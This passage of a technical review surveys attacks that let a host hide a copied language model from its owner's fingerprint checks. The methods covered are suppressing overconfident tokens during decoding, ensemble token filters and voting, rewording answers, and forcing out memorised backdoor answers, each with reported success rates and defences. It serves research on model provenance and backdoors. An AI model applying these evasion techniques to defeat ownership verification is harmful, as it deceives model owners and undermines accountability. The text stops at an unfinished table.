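These attacks damage ordinary answers because the host applies them to every query. Nasery and colleagues reduce the damage by detecting overconfidence. In the simplest version, the host suppresses the most likely tokens only at steps where the top probability exceeds a threshold. SuppressNeighbor uses two thresholds. The host adds a token to the block list only if its probability exceeds the first, and later blocks that token only if its probability exceeds the second.

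Adding the detector to SuppressTop-k and SuppressNeighbor restored most of the lost utility on models with ImF fingerprints, and the ASR stayed high. On most ordinary text, the model is not certain enough to trigger the detector, so the host does not suppress those words.

However, a good model is also nearly certain of many correct facts. Suppression therefore still does harm, mainly on short questions with one right answer, which fits the losses on TriviaQA. A verifier might test for tampering by asking very easy factual questions and checking whether the service avoids the obvious answers. Avoiding them would suggest that the host was suppressing words, but would not show whose model it was running. Nasery and colleagues did not try this test.

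Nasery and colleagues argue that an owner could not escape the detector by training the fingerprint less thoroughly, because ordinary fine-tuning erases weakly memorised fingerprints. Their evidence comes from the earlier paper, in which Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on everyday instructions. About 97% of the fingerprints survived. When they limited how far the fingerprint training could move the model from its original behaviour, the model scored better on general benchmarks, but only 77% survived. The lost fingerprints had also been less probable than the others before fine-tuning.

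This argument matters less if the host serves the copied model unchanged, since nothing then erases the fingerprint. But the owner has to choose the fingerprint's strength before knowing what a host will do. A weak fingerprint is also easier to displace with a new system prompt, as the example of a 60% answer showed. The owner therefore risks making the fingerprint either strong enough for the detector to notice or weak enough for an unfamiliar prompt or further training to remove.

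### Results for six schemes

Nasery and colleagues tested their attacks, usually with the detector, on six fingerprinting schemes planted in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their results under the looser matching rules.

| Scheme | Fingerprints | What counts as a match | ASR | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 16 | Keyword | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | 128 | Substring | 95% | Under 6% |
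| Scalable Fingerprinting | 16 | Substring | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | 16 | Very similar wording | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 16 | Substring | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 16 | Keyword in any of four answers | About 70% on Llama, 95% on Qwen | Very little |

One of Instructional Fingerprinting's safeguards creates a weakness. To stop the model from giving the secret answer to every garbled message, the owner also trains it to apologise and call other such messages random. That apology starts with "I", which is often the second most probable opening for a real fingerprint query, so if the host blocks only the top token, the model apologises instead. This gave an ASR of 100% under prefix matching, but about 50% on Llama-3.2-1B and almost 70% on Qwen-2.5-7B under keyword matching. Stronger suppression raised both to 100%.

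Chain&Hash held up better because its training puts random tokens around the question, which apparently teaches the model to give the secret word later in an answer as well as at the start. When the host blocks the word at the start, it often appears later. But its probability is then abnormally high, so the detector can catch it while leaving most ordinary words alone.

Under suppression, the model no longer began its answer to the bougainvillea question with "Every". It gave a better answer, that the thorns are modified branches that protect the plant. A longer run of SuppressTop-k on the same question produced made-up plant parts called "B-brachysomes", so heavy suppression can also introduce errors.

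The 95% ASR for Chain&Hash still leaves about six matches among 128 queries. If an unrelated model had a one in 256 chance of matching on each query, it would get six or more matches about once in 70,000 tests. The real chance is probably higher, since a common word such as "Every" can turn up anywhere in an answer. A verifier would have to measure how often unrelated models produce such matches before relying on six of them.

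Scalable Fingerprinting gives an example in which loose matching accepts an accidental match. The expected response was the single token "Pl", which the model continued as "Plum blossoms". Under suppression, the answer began "Answer: Plunge into the sea", which passes substring matching because it still contains "Pl". "Plants" would also pass, and many models might mention plants when asked about a beautiful natural phenomenon. SuppressNeighbor with the detector removed every match, including accidental ones.

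ImF answers are whole sentences, so the host has to suppress words at more steps. Changing one word breaks an exact match, so Nasery and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted a score above 0.9 as a match.

For the request to summarise scientific journals, the expected answer mentions environmental issues, fossil fuels, bleaching and anonymity. One suppressed answer covers almost the same points in a different order and scores about 0.67. Lowering the threshold to accept it would risk accepting unrelated models, which would probably mention these points too because the request asks for them. SuppressTop-k reduced the overlap further than SuppressNeighbor but damaged the text more, in one case changing "bleaching" to "bleeding".

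### Facts edited into the weights

The two remaining schemes insert the fingerprint by knowledge editing, a technique developed for correcting individual facts in a model, rather than by repeated training. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links short phrases in capitals with unexpected answers, so the model responds to "INITIAL RELEASE" with "SPRING" and to "CELEBRITY ANALOGY" with "STEPHEN CURRY".

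Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which works somewhat like a memory. A matrix *W* in it turns an internal pattern *k*, which represents the input, into an output *v*, which influences the next word. The owner computes the pattern $k_*$ that the trigger produces and searches for an output $v_*$ that would lead to the secret answer. The owner then looks for a small change Δ to the matrix:

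$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|(W+\Delta)k_*-v_*\|^2+\|\Delta K_0\|^2+\|\Delta K_p\|^2$$

The first term connects the trigger to the secret answer. The other two keep the model's behaviour nearly unchanged on $K_0$, the patterns that ordinary text produces, and $K_p$, the patterns of fingerprints already planted. FPEdit also allows only changes that have almost no effect on $K_0$. A formula gives the solution directly, so planting ten pairs in Llama-2-7B takes less than two minutes.

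The fingerprints worked every time on all four main models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested, even with ordinary random sampling. But their verifier checks only whether the answer begins with the expected phrase, and Nasery and colleagues could defeat that rule with very little loss of utility.

Under substring matching, suppressing FPEdit fingerprints harmed the host's ordinary output more than suppressing those of any trained scheme. Nasery and colleagues found that editing leaves the model less overconfident about the secret answer than training does, so the overconfidence is harder to detect. The host therefore has to suppress words at more decoding steps, which affects more ordinary words. The paper's summary table nevertheless lists an ASR of 100% for FPEdit, which probably refers to prefix matching.

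The FPEdit fingerprints also challenge the argument that a less conspicuous answer must be easy to forget. An average of 98% of them still worked after full fine-tuning on everyday instructions, and almost all did after fine-tuning with LoRA. If editing makes an answer both less conspicuous and durable, an owner may not have to choose between the risk of detection and the risk of forgetting. But the findings on conspicuousness and durability come from different teams, which used different models and numbers of fingerprints, so settling this would require measuring confidence and survival in the same edited models.

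*EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the fingerprint a fact that the model can express in many ways. It starts with lists of 256 invented authors, 256 novels and 256 protagonists. A hash of the owner's identity selects one from each list, and an edit to the model makes it name that protagonist as the hero of that novel. In the paper's example, the model answered before the edit that the hero of Caleb Thornfield's *The Golden Legacy* was Elias Thornfield, and after it that the hero was Valen Aurelius.

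The owner includes several phrasings of the question in the edit so that the fact doesn't depend on one wording. The edit also covers questions about other novels by the same author and about another author's novel with the same title, to keep the new name out of those answers.

SuppressNeighbor was ineffective against EditMF, probably because the model can open with a phrase such as "The protagonist is", in which case the first step doesn't reveal the name. SuppressLookahead can find the name because drafts with different openings contain the same one. Its ASR was 100% with one query per fingerprint.

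Nasery and colleagues then asked each question in four phrasings and counted a match if at least one answer contained the right name. The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 95% on Qwen-2.5-1.5B but only about 70% on a Llama model. With 16 fingerprints, about one would still match on Qwen and five on Llama. Correctly naming the heroes of five nonexistent novels would be very strong evidence, while a single match would be easier to dispute.

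Using four phrasings helps the verifier because the host must suppress the name in every answer. If the host succeeded with probability *s* on each phrasing, independently of the others, it would hide the fingerprint with probability $s^4$. An ASR of 70% would then correspond to a success rate of about 91% per phrasing. The outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, since the host applies the same method to each phrasing, but the calculation shows how an attack that is fairly reliable on single phrasings can still fail on a large share of the fingerprints.

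Extra queries help the owner only if the decision rule allows some mismatched answers. EditMF's rule requires every answer to match exactly, so extra queries would make evasion easier, because suppressing a single name would be enough to fail the test.

The very small loss of utility is surprising, since SuppressLookahead should also pick out the answers to factual questions. Nasery and colleagues report losses by benchmark for SuppressTop-k and SuppressNeighbor but not for SuppressLookahead, so its loss on short factual answers could be larger than its average loss.

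An average of 93% of EditMF's fingerprints also survived the GRI prompt. But none survived when Wu, Zhou and colleagues averaged a fingerprinted model's weights equally with those of a clean copy, whereas all the fingerprints that Instructional Fingerprinting and ImF had planted by full fine-tuning did. So EditMF seems to fit the idea that less conspicuous fingerprints are easier to remove, while FPEdit doesn't, although the two tests changed the weights in different ways.

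### Longer answers, reasoning models and later schemes

These suppression tests used only chat models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models lost less utility when Nasery and colleagues interfered with their decoding, so suppressing words in a much larger model might reduce its utility even less.

The tests also used short answers. The verifier normally asked for one answer per fingerprint and read at most 24 tokens of it, and suppression could cover almost two-thirds of those tokens. A longer answer would give the secret word more chances to appear, as it did with Chain&Hash. The host could respond by suppressing words for longer, but this would harm ordinary users more.

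Nasery and colleagues did not test models that reason before they answer or that use tools. Suppressing the first tokens of a reasoning model's output would affect its reasoning, and the suppression might end before the answer begins. A host could instead start suppressing tokens when the answer begins, but by then the model might have written the secret word in its reasoning, making it more likely to repeat the word in its answer. When a model calls a tool, it must write function names and brackets exactly, and it often gives these tokens probabilities near 1. The detector could therefore mistake them for fingerprints and suppress them, which would break the call.

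Attacks on decoding have since developed further. Fu and colleagues' token filter, for example, compares the likely next words of several models. Some newer fingerprints still depend on the weakest matching rule. Cui and colleagues' mixed-language scheme, for example, checks whether an answer begins with the expected text. Their threat model includes input filters and changes to the weights, but not suppression during decoding.

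Li and colleagues argue that FPEdit and similar schemes may not do enough to make the secret answer robust. They favour requiring its log-probability to exceed that of the alternatives by a set margin, and giving the model several ways to produce an acceptable answer. A larger margin should help against high temperatures and unfamiliar prompts, but it would also make the answer easier for an overconfidence detector to find. Having several ways to answer might compensate for this if the host failed to block all of them.

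Other recent schemes do not rely on any one answer. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reads the owner's identity from the answers to many questions and uses an error-correcting code to tolerate a limited number of wrong answers. It tests the scheme against system prompts and paraphrasing. PROSE, by Sun and colleagues, marks the structure of a concluding sentence, so it has no fixed secret word for a host to block. That should make it harder to suppress with these three attacks, but its threat model does not include a host that interferes with verification.

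## Using other models to replace or rewrite the answer

A host that suppresses words during decoding has to guess which ones belong to a fingerprint, because a model can assign as high a probability to a simple fact, such as the capital of France, as to a secret answer. A second model makes the guess much easier. It also assigns a high probability to the simple fact, but unless it comes from the same source, it hasn't been trained to give the secret answer. The host can compare the models' choices during decoding, or have one model write the answer and another reword it.

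### Keeping the words that several models would use

An ensemble is a group of models that produce one answer together, usually combined because they make different mistakes. Fu and colleagues designed two attacks that use ensembles. They assume that the host knows nothing about the triggers or secret answers, and that every model in the ensemble carries a fingerprint, so the host has to hide every fingerprint.

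The token filter attack works on one token at a time. Each model lists its most probable next tokens. The host finds the tokens that each pair of lists has in common and merges them into one list. With three models, this normally keeps every token that at least two of them listed. The host then averages the three probabilities for each remaining token, counting zero where a model did not list it, and outputs the token with the highest average. All three models then continue from that token.

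Suppose a verifier asks which season would make the best neighbour, and the copied model has learned to answer "Copper". Each model lists three tokens. The figures are invented.

| Token | Copied model | Second model | Third model | Average | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 97% | – | – | 32.3% | no |
| Spring | 1% | 50% | 35% | 28.7% | yes |
| I | 1% | 30% | 20% | 17.0% | yes |
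| Autumn | – | 10% | 30% | 13.3% | yes |

The copied model shares "Spring" and "I" with each of the others, which also share "Autumn" with one another. No pair shares "Copper", so the filter removes it and the answer begins with "Spring". The host never has to recognise the question as a test. (If two lists have nothing in common, the host keeps all the tokens from both, which could let a secret word back in.)

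Without the filter, "Copper" would have won with 32.3%. The filter distinguishes the attack from UniTE, the existing method of combining models on which Fu and colleagues based it. As they describe it, UniTE keeps every token on any of the lists and averages the probabilities. An ordinary word then beats a secret word at 97% only if the other two models each give it about 48%, but they often disagree on the first word of the answer to an open question.

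Fu and colleagues tested UniTE with two, three and four models. The table gives its ASR when the copied model is Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

| Fingerprint | Mistral: 2, 3 and 4 models | Qwen: 2, 3 and 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 0%, 100%, 40% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Chain&Hash | 50%, 20%, 30% | 50%, 10%, 10% |
| ImF | 60%, 50%, 80% | 100%, 90%, 50% |
| CTCC | 0%, 100%, 30% | 100%, 0%, 100% |

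The token filter attack scored 100% in all eight combinations of fingerprint and model. UniTE's results are erratic, and the averaging argument doesn't explain why adding a third model made Instructional Fingerprinting visible again on Qwen, though it explains part of the pattern. Each figure is also based on only ten fingerprints. Still, the comparison shows that a host running an ordinary ensemble to improve its answers can't rely on it to hide a fingerprint too.

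An owner might exploit the filter's hard cutoff. If the second model had listed "Copper" with a probability of only 0.1%, the word would have passed the filter and then won on its average. Fu and colleagues saw a mild version of this with ImF, whose answers resemble normal ones. When they made the lists 50% longer, more low-probability words passed the filter and the ASR on one Qwen model fell from 100% to 90%.

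An owner could therefore choose secret answers to which other models assign a low but not negligible probability. Scalable Fingerprinting already pairs its questions with answers of this kind, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it. However, unrelated models will sometimes give such answers by chance, so the verifier needs more matches to prove anything.

### Voting on whole answers

In the sentence verification attack, each of three models writes a complete answer. Each model then computes the perplexity of the other two models' answers and votes for the one with the lower perplexity. The host returns the answer with the most votes. If each answer gets one vote, the host returns the answer of its main model, which in the principal tests is the model whose fingerprint the verifier is looking for.

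Here are invented perplexities for the question about seasons. The copied model's answer is "Copper".

| Model that votes | Copied model's answer | Second model's answer | Third model's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied model | – | 6 | 9 | Second |
| Second model | 80 | – | 7 | Third |
| Third model | 95 | 5 | – | Second |

The second model's answer wins by two votes to one. It would still have won if the second model had voted for the copied model's answer, "Copper". But if the copied model had also voted for the third model's answer, the three answers would have tied and the host would have returned "Copper". One mistaken vote can therefore be enough to reveal the fingerprint.

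This may explain much of the difference between the two attacks on ImF. An ImF answer fits its question, so another model may treat it like an ordinary answer. Fu and colleagues tested six copied models, each with two helper models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Fingerprint | ASR, token filter | ASR, sentence verification | Range over the six models, sentence verification |
|---|---|---|---|
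| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% | 90–100% |
| Chain&Hash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | 100% | 78% | 50–100% |

The 50% came from Llama-2-7B, which still gave five of its ten secret answers, plenty for a verifier who counts matches across the set.

The owners of the helper models might also check whether their models are being used. Fu and colleagues therefore tested the fingerprints of all three models in each of the 18 ensembles, 540 in total. Under the token filter, only one fingerprint produced a match. Under sentence verification, some helpers matched on two of ten queries, which could be enough to identify them.

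CTCC also failed completely, with an ASR of 100% in all six of its ensembles under both attacks. Paraphrasing had barely affected its trigger, a contradiction between two messages. The trigger presumably reaches the copied model intact here too, but the other models have learned no special response to contradictions and outvote the copied model.

The token filter still worked well when all three models carried the same type of fingerprint with different secrets, but sentence verification became less effective. This is likely because training on one scheme makes a model assign higher probability to other answers in the same format. If so, a host that relies on whole-answer voting would be easier to catch when the models it copied are all protected by one popular scheme.

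When calculating ASR, these tests count an answer as a match only if it is identical to the expected one. This matters little for sentence verification, since the host returns one model's answer unchanged. But the token filter builds a new answer, which might contain most of the expected words and still count as a success for the host. This is most likely with ImF, whose questions state the points the answer should cover.

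### What the ensemble gives and costs

Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on six question sets covering everyday physics, science, trivia, exam subjects, reading and logical inference. In every ensemble, the token filter was at least as accurate as the best single model. Sentence verification was generally more accurate than the copied model alone, apart from a negligible loss with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the copied model was much weaker than its helpers, the vote was never more accurate than the best helper.

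These gains are weaker evidence of the copied model's value than they seem, because the helpers averaged 58 to 62% across the six tests and some of the copied models were much weaker. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58% with Instructional Fingerprinting or Chain&Hash but only 25% with ImF, so the ImF training had apparently damaged it badly. Almost any helper would have improved on that. Comparing the ensemble with its two helpers without the copied model would be more useful, because it would show whether the copied model adds anything worth hiding.

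The tests also favour methods that look for agreement between models. Most of the questions have short answers or a fixed set of options, so the models' lists of likely tokens should overlap heavily. In a long explanation or a program, a strong model may use a correct but unusual word that neither helper lists, and the filter would delete that word just as it deletes a secret one. The perplexity vote is similarly biased towards the most predictable answer, even if a less predictable one is correct.

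Running three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters takes about as much memory and computation per token as running one with 22 billion, which might well give better answers. With the token filter, every token has to wait for the slowest model. Sentence verification needs three complete answers, and each model has to read the other two answers before the customer sees the first word. Fu and colleagues found three models the best compromise overall, so adding more doesn't solve these problems.

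### Replacing only the answers that give the model away

An ensemble uses its extra models on every query. A host could save money by checking each finished answer and replacing only those that reveal which model it uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) proposed this in *LLMmap* as protection for the host. In their setting, the host is a legitimate business and the questioner is an attacker trying to identify the model behind an application. An attacker who succeeds could download the same model and prepare an attack on a private copy. The same method would also help a host evade an owner's test.

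The LLMmap fingerprinting method sends a model eight queries. Some ask the model about itself, some raise ethical questions, some are requests it should refuse, and some are malformed. A small trained network then uses the answers to identify the model as one of 42 known versions. Its average accuracy was 95%, even with system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings that were not used in training. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because the network confused it with close relatives, such as a fine-tuned version of it. Those errors would still help an owner find models derived from their own.

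The countermeasure looks for answers that mention the model's name or maker, or that contain stock refusal phrases. The host replaces these with either a fixed sentence saying that it cannot answer or a reply from another model chosen at random. Both versions more than halved LLMmap's accuracy. The other model's reply worked better because it gives the network false evidence, whereas the fixed sentence only removes evidence.

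Pasquini and colleagues also showed how a questioner can get around this. Replacing the queries that provoke those two kinds of answer with other types restored most of the lost accuracy. They then tried 30 everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection, such as rewriting a sentence or listing synonyms. These reached 90% accuracy, although the network needed more answers. A host can't single out such requests without refusing normal work, and a questioner can always draw a new set and retrain the network.

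The effect on customers is harder to judge, because Pasquini and colleagues discuss it but don't measure it. Replacing the model's own refusals with a fixed one would bother few people, but a filter that flags the name of the model's maker would also block harmless answers. For example, a host that had copied one of Google's models could no longer answer questions about Google.

### Rewording every answer

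If any answer can reveal the model, the host may reword them all. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tested this defence against LLMmap in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*. A second model receives the query and the first model's answer, and rewords the answer to hide its origin while keeping its meaning.

The experiment used nine models with 1.5 to 10.7 billion parameters, and a model chosen at random from the other eight reworded each one's answers. Before rewording, LLMmap identified eight of the models in all 20 tests and the ninth in 18. Afterwards, its accuracy ranged from 5 to 45%, depending on the model. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the instruction, with averages from 24 to 47% across seven versions.

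Kurian and colleagues measured quality by the cosine similarity between the original and reworded answers. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a similarity near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The average similarity for each of the seven instructions was between 0.94 and 0.97. This suggests that the reworded answers kept to the subject, but a single wrong digit or a missing "not" can ruin an answer and barely change the score. The experiment did not include test questions with known answers, which would be a better check.

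The host also has to generate a second answer of about the same length, and the rewording can't properly begin until the first is complete. Kurian and colleagues tried adding a third model to judge the result, but it was slow and inconsistent, and added little information beyond the similarity score.

A verifier can recover some of the lost information by repeating the test. With the best instruction, LLMmap named the true model in 24% of tests and the rewording model in 17%. The rewording model changed from test to test, so the 17% was spread over eight models, or about 2% each. The true model would therefore stand out over many tests unless the remaining errors were concentrated on one wrong model. Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern could emerge.

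Better queries should help the verifier too. Kurian and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to choose the most revealing queries from a pool of 50. Three of these identified the nine models in 94% of tests, compared with 82% for three chosen at random. When the host reworded the answers to these three queries, LLMmap made between 5 and 15 errors per model. Assuming there were again 20 tests per model, it was right in 25 to 75% of them, more often than with its own queries.

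### Synonyms, polishing and translation

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show more clearly in *FDLLM* how much a text must change before its source can no longer be identified. In their study, the adversary alters the text. FDLLM is a classifier that decides which of 20 models wrote a single English or Chinese text. They built it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 90,000 generated texts, and it identified the source of unaltered texts with 96.6% accuracy.

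They then altered texts by replacing three or five rare words with synonyms, or by having GPT-4.1 either polish them or translate them between English and Chinese. The table shows the share of texts that the classifier attributed to the wrong model, with LM-D, the best earlier detector, for comparison. Each cell gives the English figure first, then the Chinese.

| Change | Similarity to the original | Wrongly attributed by FDLLM | Wrongly attributed by LM-D |
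|---|---|---|---|
| Three synonyms | 99.7% / 99.4% | 3.1% / 5.0% | 15.8% / 47.5% |
| Five synonyms | 99.6% / 98.3% | 3.3% / 6.6% | 15.8% / 48.9% |
| Polishing | 93.3% / 94.8% | 29.7% / 25.3% | 39.1% / 50.0% |
| Translation | 66.1% / 71.9% | 66.6% / 52.1% | 86.6% / 90.1% |

Swapping a few words had almost no effect on FDLLM, which misattributes about 3.4% of unaltered texts. Polishing lowered FDLLM's F1 score, which combines missed and false attributions, by 27%, and translation lowered it by 55%. If the score started at 96.6%, it would fall to roughly 70% after polishing and 43% after translation. A random guess among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

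The quality measures suggest that the altered texts were still usable. Polishing shortened English texts by an average of 57 tokens and Chinese texts by 16, so some detail may have been lost. The translations averaged 0.68 on COMETKiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality, and perplexity rose by 10% for English and 1.5% for Chinese. Fu, Chen and colleagues take these results to mean that the content was preserved.

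An English-speaking customer does not want an answer in Chinese, so a host couldn't use translation exactly as tested. The host could instead translate the query into Chinese and the copied model's answer back into English, so that the customer would see only the translator's wording. But the copied model would have to be equally good in both languages.

FDLLM's high accuracy before any attack depends on the kind of text. On unaltered answers to Quora questions, its accuracy was only 50%. Popular questions tend to get similar answers from every model, so a verifier who relied on them could lose more accuracy from that choice than from a host polishing its answers.

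### When rewriting changes little

A host's rewriter can also fail to disguise the model. In an appendix to *ATTNDIFF*, a paper on a fingerprint based on attention patterns, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on four models derived from Llama-2-7B. They used WizardMath-7B to paraphrase the answers, rewrite them more freely or imitate another style. They then measured how similar each derived model's LLMmap fingerprint was to that of the original Llama-2-7B.

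| Suspect | Similarity before | Similarity after, over the three kinds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on watermarked output | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llemma-7B | 0.89 | 0.72–0.74 |
| WizardMath-7B | 0.70 | 0.61–0.63 |

Two of the four scores barely changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stress the other two and call the result a vulnerability of text-based fingerprints. Whether it would let a host escape detection depends on the threshold for a match. After rewriting, Llemma was still slightly closer to Llama-2 than WizardMath had been before rewriting. A threshold low enough to identify WizardMath from its original answers would therefore also identify Llemma from its rewritten ones.

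Using WizardMath-7B as the rewriter may have made the test less demanding. The model is derived from Llama-2-7B, so its output may have patterns similar to those it was supposed to hide, and in one of the four cases it was rewriting its own answers. It is also specialised for mathematics. A general model from another family might have lowered the scores much further.

A different task may also explain why Kurian and colleagues found a much larger effect. LLMmap had to name the exact version in their test, so a small shift could make it name a different Mistral model. An owner asks only whether the suspect is close enough to one known model. Some wrong identifications would still support the owner's claim, so a drop in identification accuracy overstates how well a host has hidden the model from its owner.

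### Style and content

Pasquini and colleagues, Kurian and colleagues, and Fu, Chen and colleagues all studied models without planted fingerprints. Their results concern style, such as favourite phrases and ways of refusing, so they don't carry over directly to backdoors. If a backdoor makes the copied model answer "Copper" to a question about seasons, a rewriter that preserves the meaning will keep that word. The rewriter will remove it only if it also corrects answers that don't fit their questions, which means doing some of the answering itself.

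Multiple-choice fingerprints such as Stemma should also survive rewriting, because a reworded answer still gives the same option. A watermark should be much less likely to survive, since it consists of the choice of words, which the second model changes.

Ensembles have roughly the opposite strengths. They remove content that the other models would not have produced, so they work well against secret answers. They should also threaten Stemma, which relies on mistakes that unrelated models rarely share, because two helpers that choose the right option can outvote the copied model. But they aren't designed to disguise style. None of these experiments combined an ensemble with a rewriter or tested answer rewriting against a planted fingerprint.

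### Would a host with another good model need to copy one?

Most of these methods fall outside the threat model of Nasery and colleagues, who argue that rephrasing answers requires a model as good as the stolen one, and that a host with such a model would not need to steal another.

The experiments on rewriting don't settle whether the rewriter must be as good as the model it disguises. Rewording an answer should be easier than finding it. Kurian and colleagues chose rewriters at random, sometimes picking a model with under 2 billion parameters, and the average similarity stayed high. They suggest that a small specialised model could do the rewriting, but they did not build one. The answers in their tests also came from small models. A small rewriter might well spoil a proof or a contract clause that only a far stronger model could have written, and cosine similarity would be a poor way to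 detect the damage. The polishing and translation tests used GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, which was stronger than many of the models it disguised. A host with unlimited use of GPT-4.1 would have little reason to steal a 6-billion-parameter model, so the objection applies to those tests.

The objection is weaker in principle for ensembles. Models of similar quality make different mistakes, so a host that already has two good models might still gain from a third. Fu and colleagues' accuracy results are consistent with this, but they don't establish it without a score for the two helpers alone. The argument also holds only if the copied model is close in quality to its helpers. If it is much better, the filter and the vote may discard what makes it better, and if it is much worse, the host could leave it out.

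A host may also have reasons to keep a model that are unrelated to quality. When Cursor left Kimi's name out of its launch, the dispute was about disclosure, and other capable open-weight models were available. A company in that position may have spent months adapting one model to its product before anyone asks where the model came from. Switching to an equally good model would mean repeating that work, whereas it could add a rewriter or a pair of helpers within days.

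Selective replacement needs the least from the second model. The host substitutes that model's reply only when an answer looks revealing, so most customers still get the copied model's full quality, and a weaker substitute does little damage. Pasquini and colleagues' countermeasure works this way, but revealing answers are hard to detect because ordinary requests also expose the model's style. With a backdoor, the host has fewer answers to find, because only the secret ones matter. The equal-quality assumption therefore protects an owner least when the fingerprint answers are easy to recognise.

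## Learning what fingerprint answers have in common, then filtering it out

A host that holds a model's weights can study its copy offline for as long as it likes and prepare a filter before it serves any answers, whereas an ensemble compares models while answering each query. Filtering works best when fingerprint answers have something in common, such as a phrase or a statistical pattern, because the host can then suppress them all without knowing any of the verifier's queries.

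### Forcing out a memorised answer

Backdoor fingerprints were considered safe from this kind of study because the trigger could be any string, so nobody could guess it. Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2025) look for the answer rather than the trigger in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*. Training makes the whole fingerprint answer highly probable, so once the model has the answer's first token, it may produce the rest even without the trigger.

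The Instructional Fingerprinting paper had already reported that its models produced no fingerprint when writing from an empty prompt. Hoscilowicz and colleagues reasoned that the answer's first token is improbable without the trigger, so the model never starts the answer. Their attack, Unconditional Token Forcing, supplies that token by giving the model each token in its vocabulary in turn, with no chat template. The model continues each one for a few tokens with greedy decoding. The attack then reruns the openings with the most probable continuations for longer and looks for anomalies such as endless repetition.

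Trying every token in the vocabulary of a fingerprinted Llama-2-7B took an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. Most of the highly probable continuations were harmless text memorised from the training data, such as the start of a common JavaScript construction. Three tokens led to repeated words, but only the fingerprint's first token led to one phrase repeated with nothing else but punctuation.

The attack brought out the fingerprint text in all six models that the inventors had released, but the text repeated endlessly in only two. In the other four, a host would have to tell the fingerprint apart from harmless memorized text by its content, which is harder for someone who, unlike the researchers, doesn't already know the fingerprint.

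Hoscilowicz and colleagues could not recover the triggers with any variant of the method. They think training raises the probability of the answer but barely affects that of the trigger. A host doesn't need the triggers to defeat Instructional Fingerprinting. In the original version, all the queries share one answer, so filtering out that phrase would defeat the test. Chain&Hash should be much harder to attack this way because its answers differ from one another and can be as ordinary as "Every", which begins many normal sentences.

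### Training the model to hide the answer

Hoscilowicz and colleagues propose a defence called Unconditional Token Forcing Confusion, which trains the model to continue the opening of the hidden answer with different text. In their example, the hidden sentence is about steganography and begins with "Zurek", the name of a Polish soup. The model learns to write about soup when given that word alone, but still produces the hidden sentence when given the trigger inside the chat template.

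A stronger version lowers the probability of each token $h_t$ of the hidden text when only the tokens before it are present:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{t}p(h_t\mid h_{<t})^2$$

The first term is the usual training loss, which rewards the right answer to the trigger, and α sets the weight of the second. If the owner pushes the probabilities too close to zero, the host gets a new clue, since an abnormally improbable token is also suspicious. The final version therefore continues training until every protected token is outside both the 100 most probable and the 100 least probable. For a hidden text of 40 words, the method protected only the first five tokens because protecting them all made training harder.

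The defence itself seems to do little harm. TinyLlama, a small model, originally scored 60.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation. Its score fell to 52.6% after it learned a hidden text without the defence, and to 55.1% when the training included the defence.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues conclude that no known attack can extract text hidden in this way. However, the defence trains the model only on inputs without a chat template. Their earlier experiments also forced the first token inside the template, which made the model output the fingerprint once instead of repeating it. They don't report separate results for this variant against a defended model. The defence also doesn't protect against suppression during decoding, because the model still gives the secret answer with very high probability when the verifier sends the trigger.

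### Counting words

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues designed Scalable Fingerprinting to hold thousands of fingerprints, partly so that an owner has spares when some leak. The fingerprints don't all share one answer, but with so many, several may use the same answer word. Training a model on that word repeatedly can make it use the word more often in all its answers.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues looked for this effect in a model with 4,096 fingerprints. They had it write many texts from an almost empty prompt and counted the words. Because words such as "the" are frequent in any text, they compared the counts with those from a model without fingerprints. Some of the fingerprint answers appeared far more often than other words.

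They did not build a filter from these counts, so there is no attack success rate (ASR) to report. Their results show that some answers stand out, but not how many of the 4,096 a host would find or how many innocent words it would suppress. A model with only 16 fingerprints would probably show little or no effect. The owner could also avoid reusing answer words, although this gets harder as the number of fingerprints grows.

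### A signal spread over the whole answer

The watermark fingerprint of Gloaguen and colleagues makes "green" tokens more likely throughout the text, rather than relying on a secret answer that an attacker could find. A secret key determines which quarter of the vocabulary is green after each token, so a token can be green after "and" but not after "the".

To create the preference, the owner starts with an ordinary watermark, which adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token before the model picks the next token. With δ = 4, the odds of a green token rise about 55-fold. If the green tokens together had a probability of 25%, they now have 95%. But if a single token that isn't green had a probability of 99.9%, the green tokens rise only to about 5%. The watermark therefore has a much stronger effect where many words would fit than where only one would.

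The verifier counts the green tokens. If an answer has $L$ tokens, of which $N_G$ are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{N_G-\gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}$$

In unmarked text, *z* approximately follows the standard normal distribution. The p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked answer of 200 tokens has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1.

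| Green tokens out of 200 | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
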